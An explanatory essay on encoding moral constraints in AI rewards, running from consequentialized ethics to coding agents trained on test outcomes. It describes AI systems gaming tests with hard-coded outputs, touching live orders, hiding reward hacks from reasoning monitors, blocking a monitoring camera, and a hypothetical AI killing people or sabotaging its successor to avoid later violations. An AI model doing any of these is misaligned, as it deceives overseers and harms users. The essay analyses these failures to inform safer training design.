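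If the assistant could answer honestly on both days, that plan would have a return of 0, higher than the other two. Lying now is the best option only if every reply available tomorrow is a lie, or if the assistant treats its later conduct as something to predict rather than choose.

Nair discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who imagines being invited to a former girlfriend's wedding. He could go and behave well, which would be best, but if he accepted he would in fact behave badly, which would be worst. On a theory that judges accepting by what would actually happen, he should decline. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, holds instead that someone who could refrain from wronging people both today and tomorrow should refrain today, because that is part of the best course open to them.

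Learning algorithms differ in the same way. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will make the best choices afterwards. PPO, the algorithm used in the SafeLife experiments, estimates it from what the agent's current policy does afterwards. Under PPO, an agent that still lies a lot halfway through training may therefore get more reward by lying now.

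### Repairs and their costs

The designer could score only what the assistant does now. Honesty then scores 0 and lying −10, whatever happens tomorrow. But the assistant has no reason to take precautions, even ones with no downside. For example, asking a colleague to handle tomorrow's questions would not raise its score.

A steep discount has a similar effect. If the two later lies are one and two steps away and the discount factor is γ per step, their penalties total 10γ + 10γ², which is less than the penalty of 10 for lying now if γ is below about 0.62. If honesty now led to a lie at every later step, the penalties would total 10γ/(1 − γ), which is less than 10 if γ is below 0.5. But at 0.5, a reward ten steps away has less than a thousandth of its undiscounted value, so the assistant would hardly pursue any long task.

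The designer could instead leave the task rewards unchanged and shrink only the penalty for lying over time. Suppose the job lasts 30 days, with at most one lie a day. If the penalty is 1 for a lie on the last day, 2 on the day before, then 4, and so on, each day's penalty is larger than those for all later days combined. This is an ordinary per-step reward with the date in the state, and under it, preventing later lies never justifies lying today, however many there would be. However, the penalty for a lie on the first day is 2²⁹, or about 537 million. A one in a million chance of lying on the first day is then more than 500 times as bad as a certain lie on the last.

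Removing lies from the list of available actions restores the prohibition without any numbers. The ban also applies tomorrow, so the designer has to make sure that an honest reply, such as declining to answer, is always available. The designer can also keep the penalty for lies that the ban misses, so that the assistant chooses the honest reply that should lead to the fewest later lies, which here is asking the colleague for help. This combination works well if something can recognise a lie before the assistant tells it, which is hard for the reasons shown in the car seller example.

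A ban also allows no exceptions. Portmore thinks a person who has promised to help a friend move may break that promise if doing so saves someone from losing a limb, or stops a million other people from breaking similar promises. The philosopher Frances Kamm would write such exceptions into the description of the forbidden act, but the designer then has to think of them all in advance.

The remaining repair is a ranking relative to agent and time, in which the assistant's own lie today carries a penalty of 30 and each of its later lies a penalty of 10. Lying now to prevent two later lies then returns −30, and honesty returns −20. The weights determine the exceptions, since the assistant would lie now to prevent four later lies. But its ranking changes every day. Suppose the assistant foresees on Monday that one lie on Tuesday would prevent two on Wednesday. Telling that lie is better by Monday's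 ranking, at −10 against −20, but worse by Tuesday's, at −30 against −20. On Monday, the assistant would give up as much as 10 units of reward to commit itself to a lie that it would refuse to tell on Tuesday. The shrinking penalties avoid this kind of reversal because the penalty for each date never changes.

### The consequentializer's recipe

Moral philosophers use relative rankings to *consequentialize* theories. They look for a ranking of outcomes such that choosing the highest-ranked outcome always agrees with the theory. Brown quotes a simple recipe from James Dreier (1993), which is to build the features of an act that are relevant under the theory into its consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, "a promise has been broken" becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, avoiding that consequence takes priority over everything else.

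According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the general procedure is to rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. Sen's as-if preference for the person who leaves the last mango worked the same way. In Abe's case, the ranking must also be Abe's own. He ranks the outcome in which he breaks his promise below the one in which Bert and Carl break theirs, while a bystander can rank them in the opposite order. The usual justification is that people have a special responsibility for their own promises.

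Portmore accepts this justification and treats keeping one's promises as one aim to be weighed among several. His main evidence is a pair of cases from Lopez and colleagues (2009). In the first, Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house, but he can keep only his promise to Mark or the other two. It seems he should break the one to Mark. In the second, breaking it would only enable someone else, David, to keep his two promises to Bill and Frank, and Joe should not break it. This suggests that people should minimise their own broken promises but not everyone's. If Mark is the first to move, a ban on breaking a promise today gets the first case wrong, while a fixed penalty for each of Joe's own broken promises gets it right.

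Kamm's guilty bomber case supports the opposite view. A man has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots someone else and puts the body over it. Shooting would mean he kills one person instead of five, but it still seems wrong. Portmore replies that the man should minimise how often he treats people as mere means, not how many deaths he causes. He has already treated the five that way, and shooting would add a sixth.

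In a reward, this depends on when the agent incurs the penalty. If it incurs the penalty when somebody dies, it loses one unit by shooting and five by refusing. If it incurs the penalty when it plants the bomb or pulls the trigger, it has already incurred the penalty for the five, and shooting only adds to it.

### Three conditions

Dreier holds that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist equivalent. Brown shows that many familiar theories have none if the ranking must be the same for everyone. In Brown's model, a person faces a finite set of possible worlds, and a theory says which of them the person may choose. The theory is consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of worlds has the permitted worlds at the top in every choice. This holds if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

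| Condition | What it requires | A theory that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | Any two people choosing from the same worlds have the same permissions | A side constraint against violating rights |
| No moral dilemmas | Every choice includes a permitted option | Absolute bans that can conflict |
| Dominance | If x is permitted and y forbidden in one choice, y is forbidden in every choice that includes x | A theory that accepts any outcome close enough to the best |

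Under the side constraint, Abe and Bert must choose differently between the same two worlds. Abe must choose the one in which only Bert violates a right, and Bert must choose the one in which only Abe does.

Brown's example of a rule that violates dominance permits any world with at least 80 per cent of the well-being in the best one available. If the options have well-being of 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is permitted and 80 is not. If 60 replaces 120, the cut-off falls to 80, so 100 and 80 are both permitted. The rule about the last mango also violates dominance.

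To prove that the conditions are sufficient, Brown builds the ranking from choices between two worlds, where a permitted world ranks at least as high as the other. The ban on dilemmas ensures that every pair has a ranking, dominance makes the pairwise rankings consistent with one another, and neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone. Conversely, if each outcome has a single number and people must choose the outcome with the highest number, all three conditions hold.

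The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one answer from consequentializers, which is to represent a dilemma as a cycle. A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, so every option is worse than some other. Brown rules this out by requiring a transitive ranking. A reward also rules it out, because numbers cannot be ranked in a cycle.

The obvious answer to the failure of neutrality is to rank pairs of a world and a person. Brown objects that such a ranking is never unique. Each person compares only their own pairs, so moving Abe's pairs up or down relative to Bert's changes nobody's permissions. This matters when asking whether there is a single good that everyone should maximise, but not to a designer, who can give each agent its own reward without deciding how one agent's units compare with another's.

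### "I" and "he"

In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard tries to reconcile constraints with a single, agent-neutral ranking. In one case he discusses, Hans, Franz and Jens each have to decide whether to kill someone to stop the other two from killing. If Hans must not kill, "Jens and Franz kill" has to rank above "Hans kills". "Hans kills" ranks above "Hans and Franz kill", because fewer killings are better. So "Jens and Franz kill" ranks above "Hans and Franz kill". The same argument from Jens's side gives the opposite order, which is a contradiction.

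Howard solves this by ranking outcomes as they appear to the person choosing. Lois Lane can phone Superman or Clark Kent to save the world and doesn't know that they are the same man. She values Superman's arrival at 10 and Clark's at 1, and is 99 per cent sure that whoever she phones will arrive. Phoning Superman has an expected value of 9.91 and phoning Clark 1.09, so she should phone Superman, even though the same man would come either way.

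Similarly, "I kill", as Hans thinks it, is a different outcome from "Hans kills". Such a first-person outcome can appear only in the choices of the person thinking it, so Howard can avoid the contradiction while ranking every "I kill" below every outcome in which two other people kill.

Howard's ranking applies to representations of events, so an event can rank worse when someone thinks of it as "mine". This may seem odd, but Howard replies that two paintings of the same landscape can differ in beauty. Howard claims only that a consequentialist who accepts constraints can coherently accept this value, not that it is independently plausible.

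In robots, Howard's proposal would be a single reward program, installed in every machine, that subtracts 30 if "I" break a promise and 10 if another machine does. Agent-relative value would be a separate program for each machine, with that machine's serial number written in. The machines would behave identically under either approach, and Howard acknowledges that the two are closely related formally. The choice between them matters for what "good" means, but not for what rewards can express.

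### Matching the verdicts

In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder grants that every theory has a suitable ranking and asks what follows. Portmore thinks a consequentialized theory is more attractive than the original, while Dreier thinks the two are the same theory in different notation. Schroeder points out that they cannot both be right, because a theory cannot be more attractive than itself.

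Schroeder's main objection is to Dreier. Many people who believe in constraints think that an outcome's goodness is only one reason to choose an act. Nozick, for example, considers a theory that people should maximise the happiness of all living beings, within strict limits on what they do to humans. Happiness comes in degrees and allows trade-offs, while the limits sort acts into permitted and forbidden. A single ranking can reproduce the theory's verdicts, but it merges these two parts.

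A combined ranking loses some information. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many people who believe in constraints would say this is wrong but has better results than leaving the children unvaccinated. In a combined ranking, the secret vaccination ranks at best just below the least good permitted act, next to giving slightly too little to charity. Schroeder thinks the two kinds of wrong may call for different responses, for example in punishment or forgiveness.

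Dreier replies that people have no concept of a good outcome that is independent of what they should choose. If one theory calls equality good and another says only that it helps make acts right, but equality plays the same role in both, the difference is only verbal. Schroeder agrees about equality but not about constraints, which work differently from happiness.

Portmore has another reply that does not require the two theories to be the same. Respect for persons can explain why Abe should prefer keeping his promise, and that preference can then explain why breaking it is wrong. A ranking can therefore be part of the explanation without being its starting point. This answers the complaint that Abe only wants to keep his own hands clean, but it does not recover the difference between the doctor and the stingy donor. A designer who needs that difference should store the two scores separately,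 even if the agent acts on their combination.

### When everything maximises something

If rankings can vary with the person, the time and the available options, they can reproduce almost any theory. "An act is right if it maximises the good" then comes close to "an act is right if it is right", the emptiness Brown wanted to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories can be redescribed in other directions too. For example, utilitarianism becomes a version of Kant's theory if an act is said to respect humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure.

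The same problem came up in a debate about advanced AI. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy the four axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Some people concluded that a capable AI would pursue goals in the world and might override humans to reach them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this does not follow. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history highest. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises a utility function that ranks those exact twitches highest.

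The construction also works for any deterministic policy. The reward is 1 for every history in which the agent always does what the policy prescribes, and 0 for all others. The policy then returns 1, and any policy whose behaviour ever differs returns less. The construction does not work for random policies, such as the hospital robot's best policy, which could not be the only optimal one under any trajectory reward. Even utilities over whole histories therefore rule out some policies as uniquely optimal, though not twitching.

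Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, distinguishes preferences over future states from preferences over trajectories. An agent that cares only about a future state will lie or resist shutdown if that makes the state more likely. An agent with preferences over trajectories can also care about how it gets there. The theorem allows both kinds of preference, so predicting dangerous behaviour requires an assumption about which kind the agent has. Developers may well train systems to care mostly about results, but the evidence for that has to come from how they are trained, not from the theorem's axioms.

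Both fields answer the charge of emptiness by limiting what an agent can be said to maximise. Without such a limit, we learn little from the claim that it maximises something. Brown requires one ranking for everyone, and Byrnes's first category counts only future states. Another useful limit is to require a short description. A utility function that lists every movement is as long as the behaviour it describes and predicts nothing new, but one that subtracts 10 for each lie predicts what the assistant will do with customers it has never met.

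### A rule-following AI that kills

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI can follow a respectable moral theory and still be extremely dangerous. Many people who believe in constraints hold that the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting, so harming someone is permissible only if the benefits are far greater than the harms. But creating a person causes both the pains and the pleasures of that person's life, and the pleasures may not be far greater, in which case creating people is wrong on this view.

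D'Alessandro's concern is that an AI with this belief might kill people to prevent its own later acts. It would not kill people to stop them from having children, since constraints limit only its own acts, just as Abe may not break his promise to stop Bert and Carl. But suppose it expects people to use it, or a later version of it, to settle other galaxies or mass-produce digital minds, which could bring 10²³ or even 10³⁸ beings into existence. If its rule is to minimise its own violations over time, it may kill the 10¹⁰ or so people alive now to prevent this. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the lie told today. If creating a being counts as much as killing one, even a one in a trillion chance of creating 10²³ beings outweighs killing everyone alive.

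The AI could refuse to help or shut itself down instead. D'Alessandro replies that its owners would probably replace or modify it, and that it might regard the new version as itself. Several philosophers defend a duty to violate fewer rights now to avoid violating more later, so the AI's rule is not eccentric.

The best answer is to prohibit the AI from killing now, whatever it or its successors might do later. The prohibition has to be absolute, because if the AI's own present acts merely counted for more, enough later violations could still outweigh them. Portmore, for instance, would permit one murder to prevent perhaps dozens of one's own later murders, and 10²³ violations would outweigh almost any finite weight. But D'Alessandro points out that absolute prohibitions have trouble with risk, as the delivery robot did.

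One could also reject the premise that creating people with good lives is wrong. D'Alessandro accepts a similar reply to the related argument that people should do as little as possible because everyday acts change who is born and so cause harm. In that reply, Unruh (2023) holds that doing harm is no worse than allowing it if the act does not increase anyone's prior risk of suffering harm. It is less clear that this covers the deliberate creation of new people.

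A ban on killing would also leave the AI other ways to limit its future violations. D'Alessandro mentions that it might sabotage the development of its successor before switching itself off, so the designer would have to forbid that as well.

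## The coding agent: rewards for passing tests

An online shop charges $2 per kilogram for delivery, but a bug in its software drops fractions of a kilogram, so a 2.5 kg parcel costs $4 instead of $5. The shop asks a language model to fix the bug. The model works as an agent, opening files, editing code, running commands and reading their output. When it finishes, a program runs two tests, one checking that a 3 kg parcel costs $6 and the other that a 2.5 kg parcel costs $5. The agent gets a reward of 1 if both pass and 0 otherwise. Developers train coding models by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks like this.

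The agent can earn the 1 in at least four ways:

| What the agent does | The code it leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Removes the rounding | Correct |
| Removes the rounding and a line that rejected negative weights | Charges −$6 for a parcel of −3 kg |
| Adds a line that returns $5 whenever the weight is 2.5 | Still charges $2 for 1.5 kg |
| Tries the change on live customer orders, restores them, then removes the rounding | Correct |

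In the first case, the agent fixes the bug honestly. In the second, it damages something that no test covers, and in the third, it passes the tests without fixing the bug. In the fourth, it breaks the shop's rule against touching live orders. All four cases produce the same test results, so any reward computed from those results is the same for all of them.

Two more tests, for 1.5 kg and −3 kg, would catch the second and third. No test of the code can catch the fourth, because it leaves the same code as the honest repair. To penalize it, the reward has to depend on the *transcript*, the text record of everything the agent read, wrote and ran.

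### Equal pay for every pass

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, call this problem reward indifference. Their main concern is that training can reinforce long, wasteful runs, because an agent that finds the fault quickly gets the same reward as one that rereads the same files and reruns the same tests for an hour. They also point out that some tests pass on one run and fail on the next, and that weak tests accept code that does not do what the developers intended.

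The way developers build training tasks can widen the gap between passing the tests and being correct. Han and colleagues built theirs by planting bugs in existing software, but only in functions that the software's tests exercise. In a comparison on 25 code repositories, this restriction raised the share of planted bugs that made usable tasks from 35.0 to 50.7 per cent. The restriction makes sense because an agent can't earn a reward for fixing a bug that no test can detect. But it also means that test coverage is better where the agent should be working than where it might do damage.

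When an honest repair and a shortcut earn the same reward, training can still favour whichever was more common to begin with. Suppose that on 20 per cent of attempts the agent makes an honest repair, on 40 per cent it takes a shortcut by writing code just to pass the tests, and on 40 per cent it fails. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the average reward is 0.6. In a simple model of training, each kind of attempt has a weight, and an update changes that weight by the attempt's frequency times the difference between its reward and the average. The honest repair's weight rises by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the shortcut's by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. This puts honest repairs at a serious disadvantage on hard tasks, where shortcuts are much easier to find.

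### The transcript as the state

Most of the failures in the earlier cases happened because the state left something out, such as the trampled grass or the direction of the robot's first move. A language model's state is the whole text so far, including the task, the files it has opened, its own reasoning and the output of its commands. Each step adds to this text and deletes nothing, so the state already includes the history that state augmentation had to add in the earlier cases. The final state is the complete transcript, and a final-state reward can therefore depend on anything in it, including what the agent did to the live orders.

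The same reward can also be written as a sum over steps, where each step earns the change it makes to the score of the history so far. This construction also appeared in the lawn example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses it to prove that rewards for single tokens (words or word fragments) can add up to any score for the finished text.

Suppose a run gains 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 for touching live orders. The agent reads the bug report, touches the live orders, repairs the code and passes the tests. The running score after each step could be 0, −1, −1 and 0. If each step's reward is the change in that score, the rewards are 0, −1, 0 and +1, which add up to 0, the score of the whole run.

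The proof assumes that the reward's features are enough to tell which beginnings two transcripts share. If two different beginnings have the same features, the step-by-step sum cannot match every possible score. Raw text satisfies the assumption because different beginnings are different texts.

So for a language model, a reward on the transcript can express the same things whether it is a final-state, per-step or trajectory reward. What it can express depends on which parts of the transcript the scoring program reads and which events never enter the transcript.

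The test-based reward uses almost none of the transcript. The command that touched the live orders is recorded there in plain text, but the scoring program receives only "pass" or "fail". A developer can change what the scoring program receives without changing the agent's state.

Events missing from the transcript are a harder problem. Suppose the agent runs a setup script that prints "done". On one computer, the script only installs some software, while on another it also deletes the shop's backups. The agent sees the same text either way, so every reward on the transcript gives the two runs the same score. (A speaker's beliefs can also be missing from the transcript, as with the two car sellers.) For the setup script, the developer can keep a separate log of file changes and let the scoring program read that too.

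On long tasks, the agent may lose part of the record because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a run exceeds that limit, Han and colleagues' agent keeps the most recent text and exact copies of earlier steps that a scoring model marked as important. If the step that changed the live orders isn't among them, the agent can no longer see that it has something to restore. The developer's log still contains that step, so a reward can still penalize the agent for leaving the orders changed.

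### Letting the scorer read more

If the scorer misses rule violations because it reads too little, the obvious fix is to let it read more. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* identifies a drawback of this fix when the scorer learns from people's preferences. Such a scorer first reduces each response to a list of numbers, its *representation*, and then computes a reward from the list, so two responses with the same representation always get the same reward.

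The paper has an example with three responses, A, B and C, which could be three repairs. Two thirds of reviewers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This can happen even if each reviewer is consistent, because different reviewers care about different things. If the scorer's reward depends on only one feature, and A and C share it, the scorer must give them equal rewards and so predict that reviewers will split evenly between them, although two thirds prefer C.

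With a second feature, the scorer can distinguish all three, but no rewards fit the reviewers' choices. In the standard statistical model of preferences, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a gap of about 0.69 between two rewards. The reviewers' choices would require three such gaps in the same direction, from A to B to C and back to A, for a total of about 2.08, but the gaps around that cycle add up to zero for any three rewards.

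A more detailed representation therefore reduces the error from merging different responses but can increase the error from inconsistent majorities. In experiments on synthetic data and on people's ratings of jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

This is more of a concern for matters of taste, such as which of two correct repairs is more elegant, than for rules about means. Whether the agent touched live orders is a matter of fact, so reviewers who can see the command should mostly agree about it.

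### The case for ignoring the route

Scoring more of the transcript can also reward the wrong thing, such as similarity to one reference solution when others are just as good. The reward in *TIER* avoids this by giving the full score to every valid sequence of tool calls that reaches the right answer.

The score is out of ten points and is later rescaled to between 0 and 1. A correctly formatted sequence earns one point, and valid tool names, parameters and data types earn up to three. The agent gets another point if every call runs without error and five if the final answer is right. The final answer is worth half the points because, when it was worth less, models learned to collect the points for valid calls without answering correctly. The score therefore rewards the calls along the way as well as the final answer.

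Some questions need several calls in the right order. To report the weather at the destination of the user's next flight, for example, an agent must look up the flight first. The test was DepthBench, a set of 1,710 questions that need between zero and six tool calls. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with three different rewards and measured the percentage of questions it answered correctly:

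| Reward | All questions | One call | Two calls | Four calls | Six calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and final answer only | 66.2 | 94.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Likeness to a reference solution | 67.5 | 90.0 | 14.7 | 24.4 | 0 |
| TIER | 98.6 | 99.4 | 97.9 | 93.3 | 90.0 |

These results are impressive, but they are weaker evidence for ignoring the route than they seem. The answer-only reward also ignores the route, and it did worst because it gave no partial credit. Before training, and without worked examples in its instructions, the model never answered a question that needed two or more calls, so training had almost no successes to reinforce.

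The comparison with reference solutions is more relevant, but those two rewards also differ in what they check. When the researchers removed the execution check from TIER, the reward still treated valid routes equally, but accuracy fell to 71.3 per cent, close to the 67.5 per cent for reference solutions. Most of TIER's advantage therefore depends on the full set of checks, not only on treating valid routes equally.

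The argument for treating different routes equally is still sound, within limits. If the agent looks up the flight, emails the itinerary to a stranger and then reports the right weather, TIER gives the sequence full marks as long as every call is valid and runs without error. A designer can penalize the email without writing a reference solution, because a rule against unrequested emails lowers the score of every route that breaks it and leaves all the others tied. Constraints on means usually work this way, excluding some routes without ranking the rest.

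### A score for the whole run

Han and colleagues wanted to rank the runs that pass. For each task, a language model writes a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. These can cover which files should be relevant, what kind of change to make, which properties of the code to preserve, how to avoid repeating useless tests, and how many steps are reasonable. A second model reads the finished run and gives it a score s between 0 and 1. The agent's reward is

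R = γ · (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) + (1 − γ) · s

with γ between 0.5 and 1. Every run that passes then earns more than every run that fails, by at least 2γ − 1, and the rubric ranks the runs within each group.

The rubric can express many constraints on means, but the formula always ranks passing above failing. Suppose γ = 0.75, and writing code just to pass the tests always succeeds but gets a rubric score of 0.1. It earns 0.75 + 0.025 = 0.775. An honest attempt with a rubric score of 0.9 earns 0.975 if it passes and 0.225 if it fails, so it earns more on average only if it passes more than about 73 per cent of the time. This is better than the test-based reward, under which the shortcut earns more unless honest attempts always pass, but a model still earns more by cheating on tasks too hard for it to reach that pass rate honestly.

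A designer who wants the rules to come first can swap the weights, giving 0.75 for breaking no rules and 0.25 for passing the tests. An honest failure then earns 0.75, while a run that cheats and passes earns 0.25. This reward has a milder form of the delivery robot's problem with risk. An agent that does nothing also earns 0.75, so attempting the task is worthwhile only if the chance of accidentally breaking a rule is less than a third of the chance of passing.

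Han and colleagues compared their reward with a test-only reward on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They trained two models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, and started both kinds of reinforcement learning from the same fine-tuned version of each model.

| | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved before reinforcement learning | 37.8% | 59.2% |
| After training on tests only | 36.2% | 61.1% |
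| After training on tests and rubric | 38.9% | 63.5% |
| Tokens per issue, tests only | 29,800 | 30,600 |
| Tokens per issue, tests and rubric | 26,800 | 27,600 |

Training on tests alone made the smaller model slightly worse. The rubric version resolved 12 to 14 more issues than the test-only version, but that gap is small for a benchmark of this size, where chance alone can easily move a score by two percentage points. The rubric version also used about 10 per cent less text, which is more convincing because the rubric rewarded efficiency.

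An issue counts as resolved when the repair passes the benchmark's own tests, so the results can't show whether the rubric reduced damage to untested code, or how often either model wrote code just for the tests. To find out, researchers would have to train one model on tests and another on scores for whole runs, give both a list of rules, and count the violations. The scorer would also have to detect the violations. When *AgentHorizon* tested language models as judges, the best one correctly labelled only about a quarter of bad side effects.

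Han and colleagues also used the scorer to rate several possible next actions before the agent carried one out, which raised the larger model's score from 63.5 to 71.2 per cent. Running several complete attempts in parallel reached 69.9 per cent but executed about three times as many actions. They wanted to save time, but rating actions in advance could also make it possible to block a command that touches live orders, whereas a reward at the end of a run can only make the agent less likely to issue such a command next time.

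### One label per run

Han and colleagues call their scorer a process reward model, but in training it gives one number after the run ends. Like the evening payment for the courier's filmed walk, that number comes late but depends on the whole run, so it can express a rule about means. The test result also comes at the end but depends only on the final code. A single late number doesn't show which of a hundred steps was at fault, so an agent may not be able to learn a rule about means from it.

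Theory suggests that it often can. Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie proved in 2025 that, if the training data cover good behaviour well enough, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from a label on every step by at most a factor polynomial in the length of the task.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how many runs an agent needs when it learns from a fixed collection of past runs with only one label per run. Each run has H steps, each step has a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and the label equals the total reward on average. To get within ε of the best return, the agent needs on the order of H⁴/ε² runs, and they prove that no method can do substantially better. With a label on every step, the agent would need fewer runs by a factor of H. If tasks become twice as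 long, the agent needs 16 times as many runs, or four times as many if the acceptable shortfall ε also doubles.

The method works because totals contain information about their parts. If supermarket receipts list the items but show only the total price, you can work out the individual prices as long as the receipts contain different combinations of items. Ren and Xie's algorithm similarly fits step rewards that add up to the labels, and it treats actions that are rare in the data conservatively. They show that judgements of which of two runs is better can replace the totals without making the problem much harder.

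The result changes if the label isn't a total. Ren and Xie consider an objective that is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, and prove that learning it can take on the order of 2^H runs. This holds even when actions have predictable effects and the data contain every action often. For example, random attempts at a combination lock with 20 two-position switches succeed about once in a million tries, and a failure doesn't show which switches are wrong. The problem would be easy if a light next to each switch showed whether it was set correctly.

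This is a worst case, and coding models usually start with some chance of success, but it still matters for penalizing broken rules. A judge who reads a whole run can report how many rules the agent broke or only whether the run was clean. The first result applies to the count because it is a total, whereas a clean run requires every step to be right. If the agent breaks a rule on 1 per cent of steps, about 60 per cent of 50-step runs are clean, and either report is informative. If it breaks a rule on half of all steps, it almost never produces a clean run and only the count helps it improve, so a designer should ask the judge for the count.

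### Approval instead of results

Some shortcuts take several steps. Suppose an agent writes tests and then code, and earns a reward of 1 if the code passes. It can make passing easier by writing lax tests. If its code passes strict tests 40 per cent of the time and lax tests every time, ordinary reinforcement learning favours lax tests, because it credits the test-writing step with the reward the code later earns.

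In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy called *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. Training credits each step only with that step's reward. An overseer supplies part of this reward by judging how good the step looks as a way to continue, given its likely consequences. Suppose the overseer in the example gives strict tests 0.9 and lax tests 0.5. With ordinary training, lax tests score higher, with a total of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 against 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 for strict ones. With MONA, the first step earns only the overseer's approval, so strict tests score higher, with 0.9 against 0.5.

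The shop assistant that scored only its present lies had no reason to take precautions for tomorrow. Under MONA, it has a reason if the overseer approves of precautions. The foresight comes from the overseer's judgement rather than from what later earned reward.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests and then code. In another, a model handled loan applications in two steps and could pass hidden information from the first to the second. The third was a gridworld where an agent could block the camera monitoring it. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the multi-step shortcut in all three, and MONA prevented it. The overseer did not have to recognise the shortcut, because reward from the second step did not count towards the first.

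MONA doesn't help with shortcuts that fit into one step. If the agent adds the line that returns $5 for a 2.5 kg parcel and the overseer mistakes it for a repair, the agent gets approval immediately. Under MONA, the agent can also miss good plans that the overseer doesn't appreciate. Even if it would have discovered by trial and error that an odd-looking first step leads to better software, it has no reason to take that step unless the overseer sees the point.

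### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and sometimes this text describes a shortcut. Penalizing these passages, which are the easiest evidence of cheating to find, discourages only the shortcuts that the model writes about. Suppose a passing run earns 1, and the developer subtracts 0.5 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest repair and an unmentioned shortcut then both earn 1, while a mentioned shortcut earns 0.5.

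Google found this pattern in a small training run in which a model's written reasoning could affect its reward. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking the reward became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google did not use this run in any model it released.

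If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 per cent, from 100 to 126, the number mentioned in the reasoning would fall from about 89 to 80, and the number left out would rise from 11 to 46. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would conclude that hacking had fallen by a tenth.

In a comparable run where the reasoning could not affect the reward, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the change in what the model wrote. It is weaker evidence about why hacking itself increased, because training on a reward that shortcuts can earn may produce more shortcuts whether or not the reasoning affects the reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for separating such causes by measuring how much different training pressures contribute to a trait becoming more common.

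The effect may also depend on how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more of this control than any current model. Developers didn't know this when it came out, according to Cheng, because the benchmark for it did not exist yet. A model with more control can presumably avoid mentioning a shortcut more easily when mentioning it is penalized.

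Developers who leave the reasoning out of the reward can still use it to improve the tests. If the agent writes in its reasoning that it will return $5 for a 2.5 kg parcel, they can add a test for 1.5 kg, and the next agent to try that shortcut will fail. The agent that mentioned the shortcut keeps its reward, so it has no immediate reason to hide the next one. Over many rounds, though, this process still selects somewhat for unmentioned shortcuts, because developers fix the ones that models mention and the rest keep earning the full reward.
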